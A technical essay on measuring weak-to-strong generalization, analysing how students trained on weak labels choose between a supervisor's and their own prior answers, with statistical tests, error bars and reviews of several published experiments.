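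None of these versions can distinguish X, which has no fixes and no breaks, from Y, which has 90 of each. The exact p-value is 1 for both. A high p-value means the test detected no net gain over the prior, not that the student copied the prior. Anyone reporting the test should therefore also give the two counts, and preferably the full table of right answers by group.

### How precise the group accuracies are

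The groups that matter most are often small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an accuracy p on n independent items as √(p(1 − p)/n), with a 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors either way. For a rate near 50% on 100 items, the margin is about 10 points either way. Y scored 60% on the items where only the prior was wrong, so its true rate there could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes about 384 items in the group, or nearly 4,000 test items if the group is a tenth of the test set.

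Even these intervals can be too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that the normal approximation behind them usually understates the uncertainty, often badly, when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. The approximation fails completely at a score of zero, which is the score expected from pure copying in two of the four groups. If a student gets none of 20 items right, Miller's formula gives a standard error of zero, while the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, runs from 0% to 16%. A score of 0 out of 20 is therefore compatible with both pure copying and a student that corrects one such item in seven.

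Test items made from the same question carry less information than the same number of separate questions, because a model that misunderstands the question may get several of them wrong together. Burns and colleagues turned each multiple-choice question into several such items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer. When Miller accounted for this kind of grouping, the standard error tripled on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but rose by only about 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. With a tripled standard error, 100 items give about as much precision as 11 independent ones.

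McNemar's test assumes independent items too. Where items come in clusters, one can instead use the paired, clustered standard error that Miller recommends:

1. Score each item +1 for a fix, −1 for a break and 0 if neither happened.
2. Subtract the average score from every item's score.
3. Add up the results within each question or passage, and square each sum.
4. Add the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of items.

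The gain over the prior, divided by this standard error, gives a test that allows for the clustering.

A small gap between the supervisor and the ceiling also magnifies errors in PGR. A one-point error in the student's accuracy moves PGR by 0.05 when the gap is 20 points and by 0.2 when it is 5 points. It is safer to test the gain over the prior in accuracy points before converting it into a difference between PGR and copy-only PGR.

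### Repeated training runs

All of these calculations treat the trained student as fixed, but retraining with another random seed, which changes things like the order of the training items, would produce a somewhat different student. Goel and colleagues found that about 10% of predictions can flip when the same models train on the other random half of a dataset, even when both halves have true labels. That would be about 100 answers on 1,000 items, while Y differs from its prior on 180.

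Researchers should therefore train the student with several seeds and give counts for each group and each seed. They should also check whether the same items are right each time. Suppose Y averages 60 right answers on 100 items where only the prior was wrong. If every item had an independent 60% chance of being right in each run, only about 8 would be right in all five runs. If the same 50 were right every time, the student would have learned something stable about those items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that averaging out the randomness in a model's predictions, in addition to pairing, lets controlled experiments detect differences several times smaller. But repeated answers from one trained student don't show how much results vary between training runs.

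The prior's answers are partly random, so sorting items by whether the prior was wrong can make a student seem to have learned when it hasn't. Suppose the prompted model is effectively guessing on 40 items, with a 50% chance of being right on each. About 20 of its answers will be right and 20 wrong. A student that guesses again will fix about 10 of the wrong answers and break about 10 of the right ones. It will score above zero on the items the prior got wrong without having learned anything. A simple check is to treat the answers from a second, equally good prompt as a student's, and count their fixes and breaks against the prior. Those counts are an estimate of how much change to expect with no training.

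### Keeping training items out of the count

The four groups should contain only items on which neither the supervisor nor the student trained. The student sees the weak label of each training item at least once during training (twice for the language data in Burns and colleagues' work) and may repeat it from memory. Accuracy then rises where only the prior was wrong and falls where only the supervisor was wrong, which can look like a general tendency to follow the supervisor. On new items, the same student might return to its prior answers. Consistent with this, Goel and colleagues found that their students agreed with the supervisor more often on training items than on unseen ones.

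The supervisor's training items are also unsuitable. The supervisor learned from their true labels, so it probably makes fewer errors on them than on new items, and the groups in which it is wrong would be too small.

Splitting items at random isn't quite enough either, because a student could use the memorised label of one item to answer another that shares its question. Burns and colleagues kept such items together when they halved their data to create the weak labels, and the same precaution makes sense when separating training items from test items.

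Testing on unseen items rules out memorised labels but not imitation. A supervisor's errors can follow a pattern, such as a preference for longer answers, and a student can learn the pattern and apply it to new items. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, Burns and colleagues often saw test accuracy on the ChatGPT preference data rise and then fall well before the end of the first pass through the training data. The student had not yet seen any item twice, so repetition cannot explain the decline. On the language tasks with large size gaps, choosing the stopping point by the true labels instead of the weak ones would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points under plain training but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

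Counting the four groups at several points during training would show what a student loses in such a decline. If accuracy falls where only the supervisor was wrong and rises where only the prior was wrong, the student is moving toward the supervisor's answers, whether right or wrong. If accuracy falls in both groups, training is doing more general damage. But experimenters should not use the counts to decide when to stop training, because the counts depend on true labels. Burns and colleagues chose the stopping point for their language tasks by agreement with weak labels on a separate validation set.

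## A published four-way split on fifteen language tasks

In February 2025, Goel and colleagues published a four-way count covering 180 weak-to-strong training runs. They wanted to know why the gain from weak labels varies so much between tasks, a question that Burns and colleagues had left open. They suspected that the gain depends on "complementary knowledge", which the weak supervisor has and the strong model lacks. A student that learns it should correctly answer some items that the strong model would miss even after good training.

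### The models and the two halves of the data

The supervisors were four open models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B, Phi-2 and Llama-3.2-3B. The students were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Goel and colleagues ran all 12 pairs on 15 of the language tasks from Burns and colleagues, including science questions, reading comprehension, sentiment and moral judgements. They turned each multiple-choice question into a two-answer item by sampling one wrong option. Every task had 10,000 training items, 1,000 validation items and 5,000 test items.

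For each task and pair, they did the following:

1. Split the training items into two halves at random.
2. Fine-tuned the weak model on the true labels of the first half, which made it the supervisor.
3. Had the supervisor label the second half, and fine-tuned the strong model on those labels to make the student.
4. Fine-tuned another copy of the strong model on the true labels of the first half. This is the comparison model.
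5. Trained only a classifier head, a small output layer, on the strong model. This gave the "initial student", which they used to measure the strong model's starting accuracy.

Goel and colleagues trained the students with the confidence loss and took most of the training settings from EleutherAI's reproduction. They did not repeat the count with plain cross-entropy, so their results can't show how much the loss term that reinforces the student's own predictions contributed.

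Step 4 differs from the usual practice, in which the ceiling comes from a strong model trained on true labels for the second half, the same items the student trains on. Goel and colleagues used the first half so that neither the supervisor nor the comparison model would have seen the student's training items. They could then sort those items in the same way as the test items. The supervisor and the comparison model also learned from the same true labels, so if only one of them gets an item right, a difference in labelled data cannot be the reason.

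### Copying the initial student would not have been enough

Averaged over all 180 runs, the accuracies were:

| Model | Accuracy | Difference from the initial student |
|---|---|---|
| Initial student | 75.1% | |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% | +4.1 |
| Student | 82.5% | +7.4 |
| Comparison model (the usual ceiling) | 86.3% | +11.2 |
| Supervisor or comparison model right | 89.2% | +14.1 |

From these averages, PGR is (82.5 − 79.2) / (86.3 − 79.2), or about 0.46. A student that repeated the initial student's answers would have scored 4.1 points below the supervisor, for a PGR of −0.58, so copying the initial student cannot explain the overall gain. Training must have corrected the initial student's answers on at least 7.4% of items.

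As many as 75.1 of the student's 82.5 points could still be repeats of answers the initial student already had right. The initial student could adapt only its output layer, whereas the student could adjust its internal layers through low-rank adapters (small sets of added weights). Some of the other 7.4 points may come from adjusting those layers, and a different source of labels might have produced them too.

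The order of the first three rows is also partly a result of which runs Goel and colleagues kept. They had tried three other supervisors, SmolLM 1.7B, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. On some tasks these were less accurate than the initial student, and training on their labels made the student worse than it had been at the start. The team removed all three from the analysis. (They also dropped one task, HellaSwag, on which both weak and strong models often scored below 60%.)

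The discarded runs are evidence against pure copying, because a student that kept its initial answers would not have lost accuracy. The weak labels evidently influenced the student strongly even under the confidence loss. But discarding these runs also removed cases in which the strong model started ahead of its supervisor, as OLMo2-13B and Qwen3-14B did in the experiments of Uzunoğlu and colleagues. In such cases, a student could get a positive PGR by keeping its old answers. The averages above therefore show that copying was not enough in the selected runs, but they are little help in estimating how often it would be enough elsewhere.

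### The student's accuracy in each group

Goel and colleagues grouped items by whether the supervisor and the comparison model were each right, then measured the student's accuracy in each group. The shares of items below follow from the average accuracies in the previous table. For example, only the comparison model was wrong on 2.9% of items (89.2 − 86.3).

| Group | Share of test items | Student right, test items | Student right, its own training items |
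|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 76.3% | 97.2% | 98.5% |
| Only the supervisor wrong | 10.0% | 71.9% | 56% |
| Only the comparison model wrong | 2.9% | 42.2% | 59% |
| Both wrong | 10.8% | 12.2% | 9% |

One passage in the paper's appendix gives "roughly 10%" for the last group on test items, but the figures for the 12 pairs average 12.2%. Multiplying out the shares and rates also gives a student accuracy of 83.9% instead of 82.5%, probably because the paper averages the rates over tasks whose groups differ in size.

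Goel and colleagues assign each group a different explanation:

- Where only the supervisor was wrong, the student's right answers must come from elicitation, because the supervisor had no access to the strong model's knowledge.
- Where only the comparison model was wrong, they must come from the supervisor, because the comparison model is supposed to express everything the strong model knows.
- Where both were wrong, they could be random flips, like the 10% or so of predictions that changed when the models trained on the other half of the data.
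- Where both were right, any of these could be the source.

The first explanation is the best supported. On a two-answer task, a student that guessed at random would be right on half of the items that only the supervisor missed, and one that imitated the supervisor with occasional slips would be right on far fewer. An accuracy of 71.9% requires some other source of right answers. The result was also stable, ranging from 67.9% to 77.2% across the 12 pairs.

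The argument for knowledge from the supervisor is weaker. It assumes that the comparison model shows everything the strong model knows, but that model is only one training run on one half of the data. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives an example in which two fine-tuning runs of one model both reach 60% accuracy but share only 20% of their predictions. Some of the comparison model's errors will similarly be due to chance in its training run, and a strong model trained differently would get those items right without help from a supervisor.

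The 10% flip rate is an average over all items, most of which the comparison model got right. Suppose that retraining the comparison model flips 10% of its answers and leaves its accuracy unchanged. Then half of the flips, or 5% of all items, go from wrong to right. The model was wrong on only 13.7% of items, so retraining would fix 5 / 13.7, or about 36%, of its errors. From the table, the student corrected only about 18% of those errors, or 2.5% of all items. The 10% figure covers weak and strong models together, and the rate for strong models alone may be lower, but a 5% rate would be enough to produce as many corrections as the student made.

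The student made corrections more often where the supervisor was right (42.2%) than where it was wrong (12.2%). Learning from the supervisor could explain this gap, but so could item difficulty, since the supervisor may get the easier items right and a retrained strong model would probably recover those most often too. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on the true labels of the second half to measure the flips, but reported only the overall flip rate. Those models' accuracy on the items that only the comparison model missed would be a fairer baseline for the 42.2%.

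Comparisons among the three strong models have a similar problem. Averaged over the four supervisors, the Gemma students were right on 47% of the items that only the comparison model missed, compared with 38% for the Qwen students. But on the items that only the supervisor missed, the Gemma students were right less often, at 70% compared with 74%. They may appear to learn more from the supervisor partly because they follow it more often, whether it is right or wrong.

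On the student's own training items, the accuracy ranking of the two middle groups reverses. Accuracy was 56% where only the supervisor was wrong, about 16 points lower than on test items, and 59% where only the comparison model was wrong, about 17 points higher. Training on the supervisor's answer to an item therefore made the student more likely to repeat it, by nearly the same amount in both groups. The student seems to have memorised labels largely regardless of whether they were right.

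Goel and colleagues concluded that on unseen items the student "falls back more often to its initial priors". Their measurement doesn't fully support the word "priors". The student's answers on test items did resemble the comparison model's more closely, but that model had been trained on about 5,000 true labels, so its answers may differ from those the strong model gave before weak supervision.

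### Why the union challenges the usual ceiling

PGR treats the accuracy of a strong model trained on true labels as the best possible result, but a student that can also use knowledge only its supervisor has could do better. Goel and colleagues estimated how much better by counting an item as attainable if either the supervisor or the comparison model got it right. This gives an accuracy of 89.2%, 2.9 points above the usual ceiling. A student that reached it would have a PGR of 10.0 / 7.1, or about 1.4. Because Goel and colleagues doubted that the usual ceiling was a real upper limit, they reported gains over the initial student instead of PGR.

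The union is a generous estimate of what a student could achieve by choosing between the two sources, because the student would have to pick the right one every time they disagree. Any two models that make different mistakes have a union above either one's accuracy, even if neither has information the other lacks. By the flip calculation above, two copies of the strong model trained on true labels from different halves could have a union about 5 points above the ceiling. The supervisor's extra 2.9 points could therefore come entirely from differences between training runs. The union is also not a strict limit, since the student was right on about 12% of the items that both sources missed.

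Goel and colleagues are still right that the ceiling is not a maximum. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, improved both the weak labels and the selection of mathematics questions, and reached a PGR of up to 100% with some models. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, studied reward models, which score replies by how much people would prefer them. They report a PGR of 1,537.5% for a Qwen3-8B student trained with the confidence loss on one harmlessness dataset. The student passed its ceiling, but a PGR that large also means that the supervisor was already almost level with the ceiling. For example, a student that gained 1.5 points over its supervisor, when the gap between supervisor and ceiling was 0.1 points, would have a PGR of 1,500%.

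Li and Cai prove that, for linear students, neither reaching the ceiling nor beating the supervisor implies the other. In the 180 runs, the average student beat its supervisor but scored 3.8 points below the comparison model. After trying several changes to the training method with little success, EleutherAI suggested that plain training on weak labels might already draw out nearly everything the strong model knew about these tasks. The comparison model's higher accuracy suggests that there was more to draw out, unless it learned something new from its true labels.

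### Gains were larger when the models made different mistakes

The other evidence for complementary knowledge is a correlation. Goel and colleagues measured how similar the supervisor and the initial student were on validation items before the student trained, then compared this with the student's gain on test items. Their measure of similarity is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

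Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each sampled from its own output probabilities. Chance agreement is that probability for two unrelated models with the same accuracies as these two. On a two-answer task, chance agreement is mn + (1 − m)(1 − n), where m and n are the average probabilities that the two models assign to the right answer. A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more often than chance, and higher values mean they tend to make the same mistakes.

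Across the 180 runs, similarity and gain had a correlation of −0.85, so students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors. Goel and colleagues found correlations ranging from −0.69 to −0.94 for individual pairs. Two other measures of similarity also gave strong correlations (−0.82 and −0.77).

Much of this relationship comes from accuracy. An initial student that guesses at random has a similarity of about 0 with any supervisor and also has the most to gain from training. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between the supervisor and the initial student, the correlation weakened to −0.35. Similarity then accounted for about 12% of the remaining variation in gain, compared with 72% before the adjustment.

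Goel and colleagues report p < 0.01 for the smaller correlation, but the 180 runs are not independent observations. Similarity depended mostly on the task and varied little between pairs of models on the same task. If the data amounted to only 15 independent points, one per task, a correlation of −0.35 after one control would have a p-value of about 0.22. The true strength of the evidence presumably lies between these two figures. They also say that they have not established causation, which would require making a model less similar to its supervisor without reducing its abilities.

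*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a plausible mechanism. It analyses a task that requires an easy, specialised skill and a hard skill that is useful across many tasks. The student has the hard skill from pretraining, and the supervisor has learned only the easy one. Training on the supervisor's imperfect labels can teach the student the easy skill while it keeps the hard one, although too much of this training can make it forget the hard skill. The two models would make different mistakes at the start, and the student would gain from a supervisor that knew less overall.

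### Adding the prompted model as a third factor

The four-way split does not settle whether the student corrects its supervisor or repeats its own prior answers, because neither of the two strong models it uses gives those prior answers. The comparison model was tuned on true labels, and the initial student was a trained classifier head.

The 71.9% therefore includes right answers that the strong model would have given when prompted, which a student could get by copying. It also includes right answers that the strong model could not have given until training brought out the knowledge. The published averages can't separate the two. They also don't show how often the initial student was right in this group, because the 75.1% of items it got right could all be among the 76.3% that both the supervisor and the comparison model got right.

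Goel and colleagues' split would give the same score to a student that mostly repeats its prior answers and a student whose right answers are mostly ones that a prompt had not produced. Suppose that the supervisor was wrong and the comparison model was right on 500 of 5,000 test items, and that two students are each right on 360 of those 500, or 72%. In the first student's case, the prompted model was right on 350 of the 500, and the student kept 340 of those answers and added 20 new ones. In the second student's case, the prompted model was right on 150, and the student kept 130 and added 230.

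Recording whether the prompted model was right on each item would divide each of the four groups in two:

| Supervisor | Prompted model | Comparison model | What a right answer from the student would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Very little, though a wrong answer would show that training did damage |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Training improved on the prompt, by drawing out knowledge or by passing on the supervisor's answer |
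| Wrong | Right | Right | The student kept a good prior answer, so copying is enough |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Training on weak labels probably drew out knowledge that the prompt had missed |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The student may have kept its prior, so the answer need not come from the supervisor |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The student probably learned from the supervisor, if retraining the comparison model does not fix the item |
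| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The student may have kept a prior answer that training on true labels destroyed |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The student learned something from other items, or the cause is chance or a wrong answer key |

The student scored 71.9% on the third and fourth rows combined. If its accuracy was high in the third row and close to the flip rate in the fourth, training on the weak labels elicited little that a prompt could not. High accuracy in the fourth row would be the best evidence for elicitation in the strict sense.

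The fifth and sixth rows split the 42.2% group. Goel and colleagues credit all the right answers in that group to the supervisor, but in the fifth row the strong model had already answered correctly when prompted. Some of what they call random flips could also be prior answers that survived, which would appear in the seventh row.

Adding the third factor to their experiment would have required no further training, only prompting the three strong models on the test sets. The main difficulty would be that some groups are small. The comparison model was the only one wrong on 2.9% of items, about 145 of the 5,000 in each task. An even split would leave about 70 in each of the fifth and sixth rows, and a rate near 50% on 70 items has a margin of about 12 points either way. Pooling the 15 tasks would help. So would training the comparison model several times and counting it as wrong only on items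 that most runs missed, because many items in these groups may be there only because of chance in one training run.

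## Items on which the supervisor and the prompted model disagree

When the supervisor and the prompted strong model give different answers to a two-answer question, exactly one of them is right. The student's answer must match one of theirs, so these items show whether it can pick the correct one. Accuracy on them measures this ability poorly, because a student that always copies the more accurate source will score well. A better measure gives no credit for always copying the same source, whichever one it is.

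### Source discrimination

Let B be the student's accuracy where only the supervisor is wrong, and C its accuracy where only the prior is wrong. Source discrimination is

J = B + C − 1

Where only the supervisor is wrong, the student follows it at a rate of 1 − B. So J also equals C − (1 − B), which is how much more often the student follows the supervisor when the supervisor is right than when it is wrong. A student that always sides with the right source has a J of 1. (Medical statisticians score diagnostic tests with the same formula, under the name Youden's J.)

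Copying either source gives a J of zero, and so does choosing at random. Suppose that the student follows the supervisor on disputed items with a fixed probability r, whichever source is right:

1. Where only the prior is wrong, following the supervisor gives the right answer, so C = r.
2. Where only the supervisor is wrong, following it gives the wrong answer, so B = 1 − r.
3. Therefore J = (1 − r) + r − 1 = 0.

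When r is 0, the student always copies its prior, and when r is 1, it always copies the supervisor. For values in between, it chooses at random, copying the supervisor with fixed probability r.

The two invented students have equal accuracy, but X, which copied its prior, has J = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, while Y has J = 0.65 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.25. The standard error of J is the square root of B(1 − B)/n₁ + C(1 − C)/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of items in the two groups. For Y, with n₁ = 200 and n₂ = 100, the standard error is about 0.06, which gives a 95% interval for J of 0.13 to 0.37.

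A student can do better than both sources on the disputed items only if its J is positive. If b and c are the shares of items in the two groups, the student beats the supervisor when bB > c(1 − C) and beats the prior when cC > b(1 − B). Multiplying the two inequalities and cancelling bc gives BC > (1 − B)(1 − C), which simplifies to B + C > 1, so J is positive. A positive J does not guarantee that the student beats both. Y has a positive J but did worse than its prior on the disputed items, losing 70 of the prior's right answers and gaining only 60.

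The averages published by Goel and colleagues give a J of 0.719 + 0.422 − 1, or about 0.14, with a range of 0.10 to 0.18 across the 12 pairs of models. This differs from J as defined above because a comparison model trained on true labels replaces the prompted model. The Gemma students average 0.17 and the Qwen students 0.12, so the two groups differ in more than the Gemma students' greater readiness to follow the supervisor. On the students' training items J is 0.15, almost the same as on test items, so memorising the labels hardly improved their choice of when to follow the supervisor.

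Even a J of 0.14 may not require any information from the supervisor. If retraining the comparison model flips 10% of its answers, as assumed earlier, a new run would fix about 36% of the old run's errors and lose about 6% of its right answers. If those rates held on disputed items, the new run would have a J of about 0.30 without training on any weak labels. That figure is likely too high, because disputed items tend to be hard and the loss rate on them is probably higher. Still, random changes can produce a positive J, because an answer that was wrong by bad luck is easy to fix by chance. With a prompted prior, the experimenter can check for this by giving the model a second, equally good prompt and computing J for the new answers as if they came from a student. A real student should have a higher J than these answers do.

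### The same two rates in other fields

Researchers who study how people use AI advice arrived at nearly the same measurement. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each review, people decided, saw the AI's verdict and decided again. The team excluded cases where the first decision matched the advice, because those cases cannot show whom the person relied on. They calculated two rates from the rest. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the AI's answer, among cases where only the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their own answer, among cases where only they were right at first.

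Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, ran a similar test on language models. They asked each model a factual question, then asked again with a document that contained either the right answer or an altered one. They defined prior bias as the probability of a wrong response when only the document is right, and context bias as the probability of a wrong response when only the model's original answer is right. The measures correspond as follows:

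| Weak-to-strong training | People with AI advice | Models with a document |
|---|---|---|
| Prior prediction | First decision | Answer without the document |
| Supervisor's answer | AI's advice | Answer in the document |
| B | Relative self-reliance | 1 − context bias |
| C | Relative AI reliance | 1 − prior bias |

Both teams saw that one rate alone can mislead. Wu and colleagues point out that a model can excel at rejecting wrong documents by ignoring every document. Adding the two rates and subtracting 1 makes this problem explicit and changes how some of the results look.

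In the hotel experiment, people without explanations followed the AI's advice 29.6% of the time when it was right (relative AI reliance) and rejected it 71.9% of the time when it was wrong (relative self-reliance). J was only 0.01, because they followed wrong advice almost as often as right advice. Schemmer and colleagues took the 71.9% to mean that people could recognise wrong advice, but people were reluctant to take any advice. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, the rates were 38.9% and 69.5%, for a J of 0.08. Each rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so if the errors are independent, the rise in J is only slightly larger than its own standard error.

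The paper also gives a condition for the person's final decisions to beat both the person and the AI working alone. In the notation above, the condition is bB > c(1 − C), but this only guarantees beating the AI. Someone who is more accurate than the AI and ignores all its advice would meet it without gaining anything, as student X does. Beating both also requires cC > b(1 − B).

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses the same two rates and adds accuracy on all items with initial disagreement. Copying would score higher on that measure, since X gets 200 of the 300 disputed items right and Y gets only 190. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a more useful distinction between losses from following advice at the wrong overall rate and losses from failing to tell cases apart.

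A recent experiment shows why people's first decisions have to be recorded before they see advice. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with AI advice that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, with explanations. The richer display raised accuracy from 61.8% to 66.9%. People followed right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). The sum of these two rates minus 1 is 0.12 for the simple display and 0.13 for the richer one. So accuracy rose mainly because people followed the AI more, as Mishra and colleagues concluded. But the 0.12 does not measure source discrimination, because participants did not record a decision before seeing the advice, and someone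 who ignored the AI and was right 56% of the time would get the same score.

For language models from 2024, the breakdown by Wu and colleagues gives these values:

| Model | Right when only its own answer was right | Right when only the document was right | J | J without "neither" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 90.1% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 90.3% | 0.23 | 0.31 |
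| Llama-3 | 20.8% | 79.3% | 0.00 | 0.23 |

The questions had open answers, so a model could give a response that matched neither source. Llama-3 did this on 26% of the items where only its own answer had been right. Wu and colleagues called its ability to choose near random, but among the responses that did match a source, it followed the document noticeably more often when the document was right. J is zero for random choice only if there are two possible answers. The document errors also included absurd ones, such as a dose ten times too high, which probably made some choices easy. (Anyone computing J from the paper's headline bias figures will go wrong, because those figures are half the rates in the detailed breakdown. For GPT-4o, the context bias is 0.304 in one place and 0.608 in the other.)

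In both fields, the decision-maker is given advice on the item it is answering. A student is given no weak label at test time, so it can agree with the supervisor only through what it learned from other items. This makes a high J harder to achieve but more interesting.

### A blended target already chooses by confidence

A positive J might still come from something simpler than learning the task. A target that blends the supervisor's and the prior's probabilities already matches the answer of one of them on every disputed item before any training. For example, if the supervisor gives the true answer a probability of 0.30 and the prior gives it 0.65, equal weights produce 0.475, so the target's answer is wrong. Raising the prior's weight to 70% produces 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.545, which makes it right.

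That might look like simple favouritism toward the prior. But suppose that on another item the supervisor gives the true answer 0.90 and the prior gives it 0.40. The same 70% weight now produces 0.27 + 0.28 = 0.55, and the supervisor prevails. The rule is to follow the supervisor when

(1 − k) × supervisor's distance from 0.5 > k × prior's distance from 0.5

where k is the weight on the prior. At k = 0.7, the supervisor has to be more than 2.3 times as far from 0.5 as the prior. If each source tends to be less confident when it is wrong, this rule will pick the right one more often than a fixed-rate guess would, and the target itself will have a positive J.

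Setting k = 0.5 weights both sources equally, so the more confident one decides the answer when they disagree. This is the best choice if the classes are balanced, the sources' errors are independent, and both sources are well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The first example is not a reason to raise k, because equal weights gave the wrong answer there when the more confident source happened to be wrong.

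A fair test of the student therefore needs an untrained average of the two models as a baseline:

1. Run the supervisor and the prompted strong model on the test items.
2. Average their probabilities with the same k as in the training target.
3. Give the answer whose average is above 0.5.

This baseline keeps every answer on which the sources agree, so it differs from either source only on disputed items. Suppose that, on the test given to X and Y, it sides with the prior on 160 of the 200 items that only the supervisor missed, and with the supervisor on 50 of the 100 that only the prior missed. Its J is 0.80 + 0.50 − 1 = 0.30, and its accuracy is 81%. Y does worse on both, with a J of 0.25 and an accuracy of 80%. Y would then show no more skill at choosing between the sources than two stored probabilities and a weighted average could provide.

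A single value of k may suit the baseline badly, so it is better to try the whole range. As k goes from 0 to 1, the baseline moves from copying the supervisor to copying the prior, and each value of k gives a pair of values for B and C. If the student has a higher B than the baseline at the same C, it has used something beyond the two models' stated confidence. A tie is no evidence that the student learned to correct the supervisor, but the student can still be useful because, unlike the baseline, it doesn't need the supervisor's answer to every new question. That could save a lot of work if the supervisor is a person.

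### When a source is too sure of itself

Choosing by confidence fails when confidence says little about which source is right. With k = 0.7, the blended target favors the prior's answer whenever the prior gives it more than about 71%, even if the supervisor is completely certain of a different answer. If the strong model answers everything with 95% confidence, the target repeats the prior's answer on every disputed item and J is zero, even though the weak labels make up 30% of the target. An overconfident supervisor causes a similar problem at low values of k. Rounding both sources to 0 or 1 has the same effect at any k, because the target then always follows the source with more weight.

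The *ClashEval* experiments show how much the scale of the probabilities can matter. Models relied less on a document when they had been more confident without it, by up to 4.5 percentage points for each 10-point rise in the probability of the original answer. Wu and colleagues then replaced the model's own choice with a rule that kept whichever response, with or without the document, had the higher average token probability. For GPT-4o, this raised accuracy on the conflicting items from 61.5% to 69.3%. Because the two sets of probabilities had very different distributions, the team then compared percentile ranks instead, which raised accuracy to 75.4%. Accuracy here is the average of B and C, so J rose from 0.23 to 0.39 and then to 0.51. Replacing responses at random, with the same prior bias, gave an accuracy of 57.5%.

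Ranking each source's items by confidence requires no true labels, which is convenient in weak-to-strong training, but it discards the difference in average confidence between the sources. If one source is right much more often, ranking will give the other too much weight.

Training can also change the calibration of self-trusting students whose target moves with their own predictions, which makes their confidence a less dependable guide. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that on a two-answer task, the average gap between confidence and accuracy can differ between student and supervisor by at most √(1 − e^(−d)), where d is their average disagreement measured as KL divergence. This limit is loose, since a d of only 0.05 allows a difference of 22 percentage points. In their experiments with the small GPT-2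 and Pythia models, larger students tended to be worse calibrated. If that holds for larger models too, the students that know the most may also have the least reliable confidence for settling disputes.

### Estimating what the strong model knows

Instead of taking the strong model's stated confidence at face value, one can train it to predict when it is right. This is the approach of *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a November 2025 paper from Alibaba. It works as follows:

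1. The strong model answers questions from a separate dataset with true labels, using a prompt with four examples. Each question gets the label "I know" or "I don't know", depending on whether the answer was right.
2. A classifier on top of the strong model learns to predict this label. Its output is P(IK), the estimated probability that the model knows the answer.
3. On the actual task, training items with P(IK) above 0.8 get the strong model's own answer as their label.
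4. The other items keep their weak labels, slightly smoothed: 90% of the new label is the weak label and 10% is an average over the labels of similar items in the batch.
5. The student trains on these labels and on the classifier's task at the same time.

The smoothing can reverse a weak label only if it was already between about 0.44 and 0.56, so the 0.8 threshold settles nearly all the disagreements. That threshold is applied only to the strong model's P(IK), but ideally its value would depend on how likely the supervisor is to be right. It suits the Qwen-1.8B supervisor, which was right on 79–84% of items, better than the GPT-2 supervisor, which was right on about 65%. With GPT-2, an item with a P(IK) of 0.75 gets the supervisor's label even though the strong model is probably more accurate on it.

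The main ablations used Qwen-1.8B as supervisor and Qwen-14B as the strong model, with the classifier trained on ARC's science questions. Test accuracies were:

| Training method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 83.80% | 78.92% | 79.13% |
| Plain training on weak labels | 88.10% | 80.85% | 81.37% |
| Best of five other methods | 89.60% | 83.33% | 82.95% |
| Smoothing without the classifier | 89.86% | 82.28% | 81.36% |
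| Classifier training without selecting labels | 89.98% | 82.56% | 82.27% |
| Selection without smoothing | 90.23% | 83.11% | 83.12% |
| Full method | 90.60% | 83.39% | 83.85% |
| Ceiling | 93.40% | 89.91% | 89.72% |

The full method scored highest on all three tasks, though it beat the best rival on BoolQ by only 0.06 points. The paper gives too little attention to the row for classifier training without selection, where the student had only weak labels for its task but also trained on ARC to predict its own correctness. This extra training alone accounted for 1.88 of the full method's 2.50-point gain over plain training on SciQ, and 1.71 of 2.54 points on BoolQ. CosmosQA was the only task where most of the gain (1.58 of 2.48 points) depended on selecting and smoothing the labels. The extra training used true labels, so some of the improvement may have little to do with choosing between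 sources.

The results were similar when the classifier trained on CosmosQA or on WinoGrande, a commonsense test, instead of ARC. But its ability to recognise what the strong model knows declined on harder tasks. The table gives its ROC AUC, for which 50% is chance:

| Task | Classifier trained on the same task | Classifier trained on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 92.14% | 89.34% |
| CosmosQA | 88.01% | 79.92% |
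| BoolQ | 85.08% | 79.02% |
| WinoGrande | 73.43% | 63.55% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 69.27% | 47.73% |

The paper calls this a degree of generalization across tasks and difficulties. On mathematics, however, the ARC-trained classifier did slightly worse than chance. A poor classifier would be as likely to label an item with the strong model's answer when that answer is wrong as when it is right.

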